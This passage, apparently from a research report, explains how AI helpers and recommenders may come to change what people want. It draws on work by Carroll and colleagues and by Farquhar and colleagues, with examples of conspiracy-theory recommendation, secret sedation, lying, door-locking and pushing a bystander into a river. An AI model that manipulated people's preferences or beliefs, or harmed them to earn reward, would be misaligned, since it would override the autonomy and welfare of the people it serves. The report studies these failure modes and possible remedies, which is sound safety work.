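An agent's best state depends on context and can change, so a helper can reduce what Doctor and colleagues call stress by changing either the agent's current state or the state it considers best. Suppose the man would rate this morning 4 out of 10, and the morning he wants would be a 10. The helper can close the gap by getting him out to his garden, or by persuading him that at his age a 4 is as much as anyone should want. Both earn the same reward for reducing stress, and persuasion may take less effort.

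In the discourse that Buddhists traditionally regard as the Buddha's first, suffering arises from craving and ends when craving ends. The teaching is about craving in general, which people give up through their own long practice. A helper would not be following it merely by ridding the man of his wish to go out. If the helper talks him into preferring the kitchen, he still craves something, and the helper chose it because it was easier to supply.

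Shrinking his wants would also make him less intelligent, in Doctor and colleagues' sense of the word. One of their examples of a shrinking self is cancer. When cells lose some of their electrical connections to neighbouring cells, they can return to the concerns of single-celled life and treat the rest of the body as their surroundings.

Philosophers discuss similar cases as adaptive preferences, wants that people have adjusted to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's example was Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Martha Nussbaum has argued that women who grow up without schooling or enough to eat may come to feel satisfied with very little, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that anyone has treated them well. The same doubt applies to any helper that measures how content the person it helps is. Adapting isn't always bad, though. A man who can no longer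 climb hills and takes up chess may be doing very well, particularly if nobody pushed him into it.

Isaiah Berlin saw that this matters for freedom too. If being free meant being able to do what you want, he argued, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want less. He thought freedom depends on how many doors are open to you, whether or not you want to go through them. A helper that counts options measures something close to this. Philip Pettit goes further, arguing that if you can't become free by learning to like the doors that happen to be open, you also can't become free by staying on good terms with a doorkeeper who could shut them. By that standard, a man whose robot can lock every door in the house isn't free even if it never locks one, and counting his open doors wouldn't reveal this.

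### Bob and Diana

If a helper can change what someone wants, its designer has to decide which of that person's wants it should serve. Carroll and colleagues formalize this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the reward function fixed, but in their version the person has a reward function R_θ, where θ stands for everything in his mind that affects how he judges an action, including his beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The researchers call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

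In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates each step 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each step 100 if the system shows him another and −100 if it doesn't. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to how he was.

One way to score the system is to judge each step by what Bob wants at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and they think recommender systems come close to it when they add up a user's clicks.

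| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If the system looks more than two steps ahead, it does better by converting him, although he objects strongly beforehand.

A defender of real-time reward could say that the numbers are wrong. If Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have given it a score low enough to outweigh all the later gains. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to outweigh that low one, and that nothing would stop the original and converted Bobs from answering each other with ever more extreme scores.

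Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and wants the trainer to nudge her, even when she is tired. Many people would say the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone. A formula that uses only the numbers has to give the same answer for both. They concede that the numbers may have left out whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that designers could ever get all of it into a reward function.

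This is also a problem for the shared-cause view. The path from the system's action through the person's wants to the system's reward is the same for Diana as for Bob, so an engineer can't use it to tell which of them the system is harming.

A helper that maximizes real-time reward can even do what a person would not want in any state he could be in. Carroll and colleagues give numbers that can be applied to a helper able to slip a mild sedative into the man's tea. When he is alert, he rates plain tea 5 and sedated tea 0. When he is drowsy, everything seems better, and he rates them 25 and 20. He prefers plain tea in both states. Yet ten mornings of plain tea total 50, while nine of sedated tea followed by one of plain tea total 185. Sedation gets the higher total because it keeps him in the state where he gives higher ratings.

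### When looking further ahead makes things worse

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person can have one of two reward functions, nothing happens by chance, and a change from one to the other is permanent. If a system that maximises real-time reward can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, it will always make the change, as long as it plans far enough ahead. It loses reward once, when it changes the person, and gains the difference at every later step. Suppose the helper loses 50 units of reward by talking the man out of his garden, then earns 1 more each morning because the kitchen is easier to reach. It will talk him out of the garden whenever it plans more than 50 mornings beyond the change.

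(Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops, but the sums work in much the same way.)

The helper in the corridor seemed to show the opposite, since it stopped blocking the way once it planned further ahead. Carroll and colleagues explain how a longer horizon can have both effects. It lets a system discover kinds of influence that take many steps, and gives it time to make up for any early losses. But it can also reveal drawbacks that appear late. In their example, a website can offer a user clickbait, which he clicks on today but which makes him trust the site less tomorrow. A system that considers only the next click always offers it, while one that plans further ahead doesn't. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

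The blocked corridor seems to be a case of this last kind, because the helper gave up options it would have counted if it had looked further ahead. Persuading the man to stay indoors may cause no such later loss. Carroll and colleagues also construct an example in which, as the horizon grows, the best policy switches between influencing the person and leaving him alone arbitrarily many times. They call the example contrived, but it rules out any general advice to lengthen or shorten the horizon.

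An engineer may not know how far ahead a system plans. A recommender that picks each video by predicting how long the user will stay on the site plans only one choice at a time, but the length of the visit also depends on later videos. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system should end up behaving as if it had planned the whole visit if developers keep retraining it on its own results and its predictions are accurate enough.

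### The man who wanted to be a poet

The child who avoided both parents stopped doing so when the designers held its goal constant. The same change would probably stop a chatbot from talking people out of their trips, but Carroll and colleagues show that holding the goal constant doesn't prevent all influence.

In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it and would rate every step of that life −10. An assistant that judges everything by Derek's original wants will push him into poetry and keep him there. It has no incentive to change his wants, since nothing it does can alter the original ones it judges by. His wants still change, as a side effect of giving him what he used to want.

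The definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes side effects like this, so Carroll and colleagues use a broader one. Under their definition, a system has an incentive to influence someone if every best policy makes that person's wants develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Derek's assistant has an incentive in this broader sense, but not in the narrower sense that the shared-cause view relies on.

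Keeping the goal fixed can also trap people. If the system first learned what Bob wanted after he had become a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovered, it would convert him again. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because he would say that he liked things as they were.

Carroll and colleagues give a similar example from a cooking game, in which a player delivers onions and plates and comes to enjoy whichever job she does. At first she likes only plates. A robot that holds this first preference constant has a reason to stop her from ever picking up an onion, in case she comes to like it. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until she starts on the onions, because each soup takes three onions and only one plate. They worked this out from the rules of the game and didn't train a robot. By the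 same reasoning, a helper that had fixed on the elderly man's garden might keep him away from the piano.

### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts. The table shows what each objective would lead a system to do. At first, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, Diana is tired, and the clickbait user trusts the site.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob and Diana | The poet | Clickbait |
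|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influences them | Leaves him alone | Avoids it until the last step |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influences them | Influences him until the last step | Avoids it |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves them alone | Influences him | Offers it |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have become without the system | Leaves them alone | Influences him | Offers it |
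| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if his wants develop as they would have anyway | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone | Avoids it |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Leaves them alone | Influences him | Offers it |
| Privileged reward | One possible self, whom the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
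| Unanimous approval | Every self he could become | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone | Avoids it |

Bob and Diana share a column because their numbers are the same, so any objective that protects Bob also leaves Diana on the couch.

Final reward leaves the most room for influence, because it doesn't count any objection the person had before the system changed him. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human ratings comes close to final reward, since people rate an answer after they have read it. Initial reward fails on clickbait because it uses only the preferences of the user who still trusts the site. That user likes clickbait, and the objective doesn't account for his later loss of trust. A frozen prediction of a user's ratings would have the same weakness.

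One of their own proposals is unanimous approval, under which a policy is acceptable only if every reward function the person could come to have gives it at least as high a score as the system doing nothing. The system then picks an acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy improves on for some possible selves without being worse for others. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but they agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage Taylor towards either career.

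The examples of Bob and Diana show its limits. In both, at least one self objects to any influence, so the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit influence that people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and use numbers they chose, so the comparison shows that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. But they also assumed that the designer knows every reward function a person could have and exactly how one leads to another, so better knowledge of people wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

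### Someone in the way of an ice cream

The constrained objective forbids the system from changing what people want. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a milder objective that lets the system change what people want but doesn't reward it for doing so.

One approach is for the designer to mark part of the situation as delicate, meaning that it's hard to write a good reward for it and an agent with a reason to interfere could easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Nobody can produce an agreed ranking of them, and even if somebody could, it might be wrong for a company to build that ranking into a machine. There are also examples in law, such as share prices, which traders may not deliberately try to move.

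The agent then chooses its action a to maximise

U(a, Z(ā))

where U is its total reward, ā is some default action, such as doing nothing, and Z(ā) is the delicate state as it would have been after the default. Everything else takes the value that the agent's real action gives it. The directed path through the delicate state has gone, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate and holds it at "on the path", the short way appears to give no reward, so the agent goes the long way.

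Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent take a random action one time in ten, so that it sometimes knocked the person in by accident. After such an accident it took the short way, because the path really was clear. They regard this as desirable in many cases, since the agent responds to what has happened without having tried to cause it. But its reward gives it no reason to pull the person out, which is a serious omission in a helper.

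The designer also has to estimate what would have happened by default. The best method, they think, is to simulate a policy that people trust. A cruder method uses a rule about how the delicate state usually changes, and the crudest holds that state at its present value. Several earlier repairs are versions of this overall approach, including the counterfactual repair by Armstrong and colleagues and the proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks. This somewhat supports the shared-cause view, because one remedy covers failures that researchers had treated separately. But the remedy also covers an agent tampering with its own reward function, which need not involve a helped agent.

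### A puzzle box and a recommender

Removing the incentive makes people safe only if the agent is unlikely to harm them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call a state that meets this condition stable, and compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses in the right places but not for someone who fumbles with it. Similarly, a website that makes you type a phrase before it deletes your files protects them from your mistakes but not from an intruder. A path-specific objective suits a state that, like those files, is safe from accidents but vulnerable to deliberate attack.

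Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that users would become more interested in whatever they saw. The recommenders earned reward for clicks, and the best ones periodically replaced the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as the delicate state, but left out users' loyalty to the site because they thought it fair to win loyalty through good service.

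Over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed the change in users' interests without noticeably harming recommendation accuracy. All three ways of estimating the default worked about equally well. An earlier method, which kept moving recommenders to different groups of users, slowed the change at first but led to more change in the end.

But the users' interests still changed. They changed somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random, and a more accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing people the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a warning about their own method and say earlier researchers hadn't acknowledged that their repairs depended on the same assumption. More worryingly, they add, the articles a user finds most interesting might also be the ones that radicalise him. A recommender could then do great harm by showing him what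 interests him, even with no incentive to change his views.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that people's political views may be fairly stable because many different influences act on them. The views of an elderly man living with one robot are probably less stable than those of a typical website user, because he may hear only one voice most days.

The approach is also hard to apply in practice. Beyond a single step, no experiment on real people can measure the effect along one path alone, so the designer needs a good simulation or strong assumptions. Beliefs are hard to observe, and somebody has to make a moral judgment about what counts as delicate.

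### Applying the remedies to the four proxies

Neither group of researchers was writing about all four care proxies, so the comparison that follows is this report's own.

The simplest way to apply a path-specific objective is to mark the whole measured state as delicate. This works quite well for inferred goals, because the helper's reward depends on both what the man wants and whether he gets it. The designer can hold what he wants constant and still reward the helper for getting him to the garden.

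For the other three proxies, it removes the help along with the harm. A helper that gets no reward for changing his options has no reason to unlock the door. Under the inequality formula, a helper with 10 and a guilt weight of 0.6, facing a man with 4, has a utility of 6.4. If it gives him 3, it has 7 left, but his payoff still counts as 4, so its utility falls to 7 − 0.6 × 3, or 5.2. It therefore keeps everything. The envious helper stops doing damage for the same reason. With 4 against his 10 and an envy weight of 0.8, it used to gain by spending 1 to destroy 6 of his. Now his payoff would still count as 10, so its utility would fall from −0.8 to −2.6. The influence reward, as before, disappears.

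The designer therefore has to divide the measured state, and mark only the part that the helper should leave alone.

| Care proxy | What to mark as delicate | Failure this stops | Failure this leaves | Help this loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Where the man is, and his beliefs and habits | Keeping him out of the corridor | Propping open doors he never uses | Taking him somewhere better, or teaching him |
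| Inferred goals | What he wants | Talking him out of his garden | Misreading him | Helping him to find new interests |
| Equal payoffs | What he reports and expects | Persuading him to report a 10 | Jamming the door when he is better off | Raising his spirits |
| Influence | His beliefs and wants | Misleading him | Locking doors | Giving him good advice |

In the room of eight cells with a passage of two, the helper gained by keeping the man out of the passage. It can't gain this way, however short its look-ahead, if it has to count his options from the passage, where he would have gone without a helper. This also works when the passage has a one-way gate, the case that a longer horizon made worse. The helper now scores 1 bit whether it blocks the gate, talks him out of using it or leaves him alone. Treating control over the man as the shared cause of failure leads here to a repair that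 adjusting the horizon couldn't provide.

If the helper must infer the man's goals and the designer marks only his wants, the helper may still have a reason to lie to him about the ice to learn what he prefers. Marking his beliefs as well would remove the reward for lying, but also for telling the truth. For example, the assistant that switched on the installation log helped only by changing what the person believed. If the assistant were scored using the beliefs she would have had without the log, she would never run her experiment, and switching on the log would be worth nothing.

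The inequality objective has to be repaired in two ways. Marking what the man reports deals with false reports, but jamming the garden door lowers his actual payoff, so the envious helper still gains from doing it. A designer would also have to change the formula, as Wei and colleagues did.

Withholding reward for influencing what the man believes or wants may make matters worse. The helper can still earn reward by affecting where he is able to go, which would favour locking doors over pointing and talking.

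A stricter remedy, the no-action baseline, requires the helper to leave the man's wants, beliefs and habits as they would have been without it. This rules out persuasion under all four proxies, but it also rules out most help, because a man who spends a summer in his garden will probably end it with different wants and habits. Carroll and colleagues found that doing nothing was the best policy under this constraint in most of their examples. An envious helper could still jam the door for a morning if that left the man's mind as it was.

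Requiring unanimous approval works better than either. Under this rule, the helper may maximise any of the four proxies, as long as every self the man could become prefers the result to having no helper. A self who wants something in the corridor would object to being kept out of it, and a self who loves the garden would object to a jammed door, a false report or a misleading signal. Unlocking the door, sharing and giving honest directions can all meet this requirement.

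So one remedy works for all four proxies, but the helper can still gain by shaping the person in any way that all his possible selves accept. The remedy works because it takes account of what he wants, which three of the four proxies leave out. That fits the proxy-specific view at least as well as the shared-cause view. The remedy also requires the designer to know how each of the person's possible selves would judge every outcome. No designer knows that, and one who did would hardly need a proxy.

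Another drawback is that the rule gives a veto even to selves that only the helper could bring about. Suppose the helper could frighten the man so badly that he never wanted to go out again. That frightened self would object to an unlocked garden door, and his objection counts under the rule even if the helper never frightens anyone. A more persuasive helper could produce more such selves, so the rule would allow it to do less.

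### If he asks to be changed

Few people would object to the man's physiotherapist changing him, because he asked her to. None of these remedies takes such a request into account. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions score what the system does and can't directly represent a person's wishes about how their own wants should change. They suggest that adding such wishes might help to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence.

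A helper could then earn reward only for the changes the man had asked for. If he said he wanted to be less afraid of the step, the helper would have a reason to build his confidence, but not to make him fonder of the kitchen. This would restore much of the help the path-specific objective loses. It would also treat Bob and Diana differently if Diana had asked for a trainer and Bob had never asked for conspiracy theories.

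But requests can conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant might respect the earlier Alice, who was thinking about her health, or the present Alice, who is giving the order. Carroll and colleagues don't claim to know which is right, but they point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of such cases, and they hope that machines might do the same.

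A helper could also shape the request itself. If it earned reward for carrying out the changes the man asked for, it would have a reason to get him to ask for easy ones. His physiotherapist could write down what he wants to change before anyone switches the helper on, and the helper could not affect that list. But the list would be out of date by the spring, and somebody other than the helper would have to ask him again.
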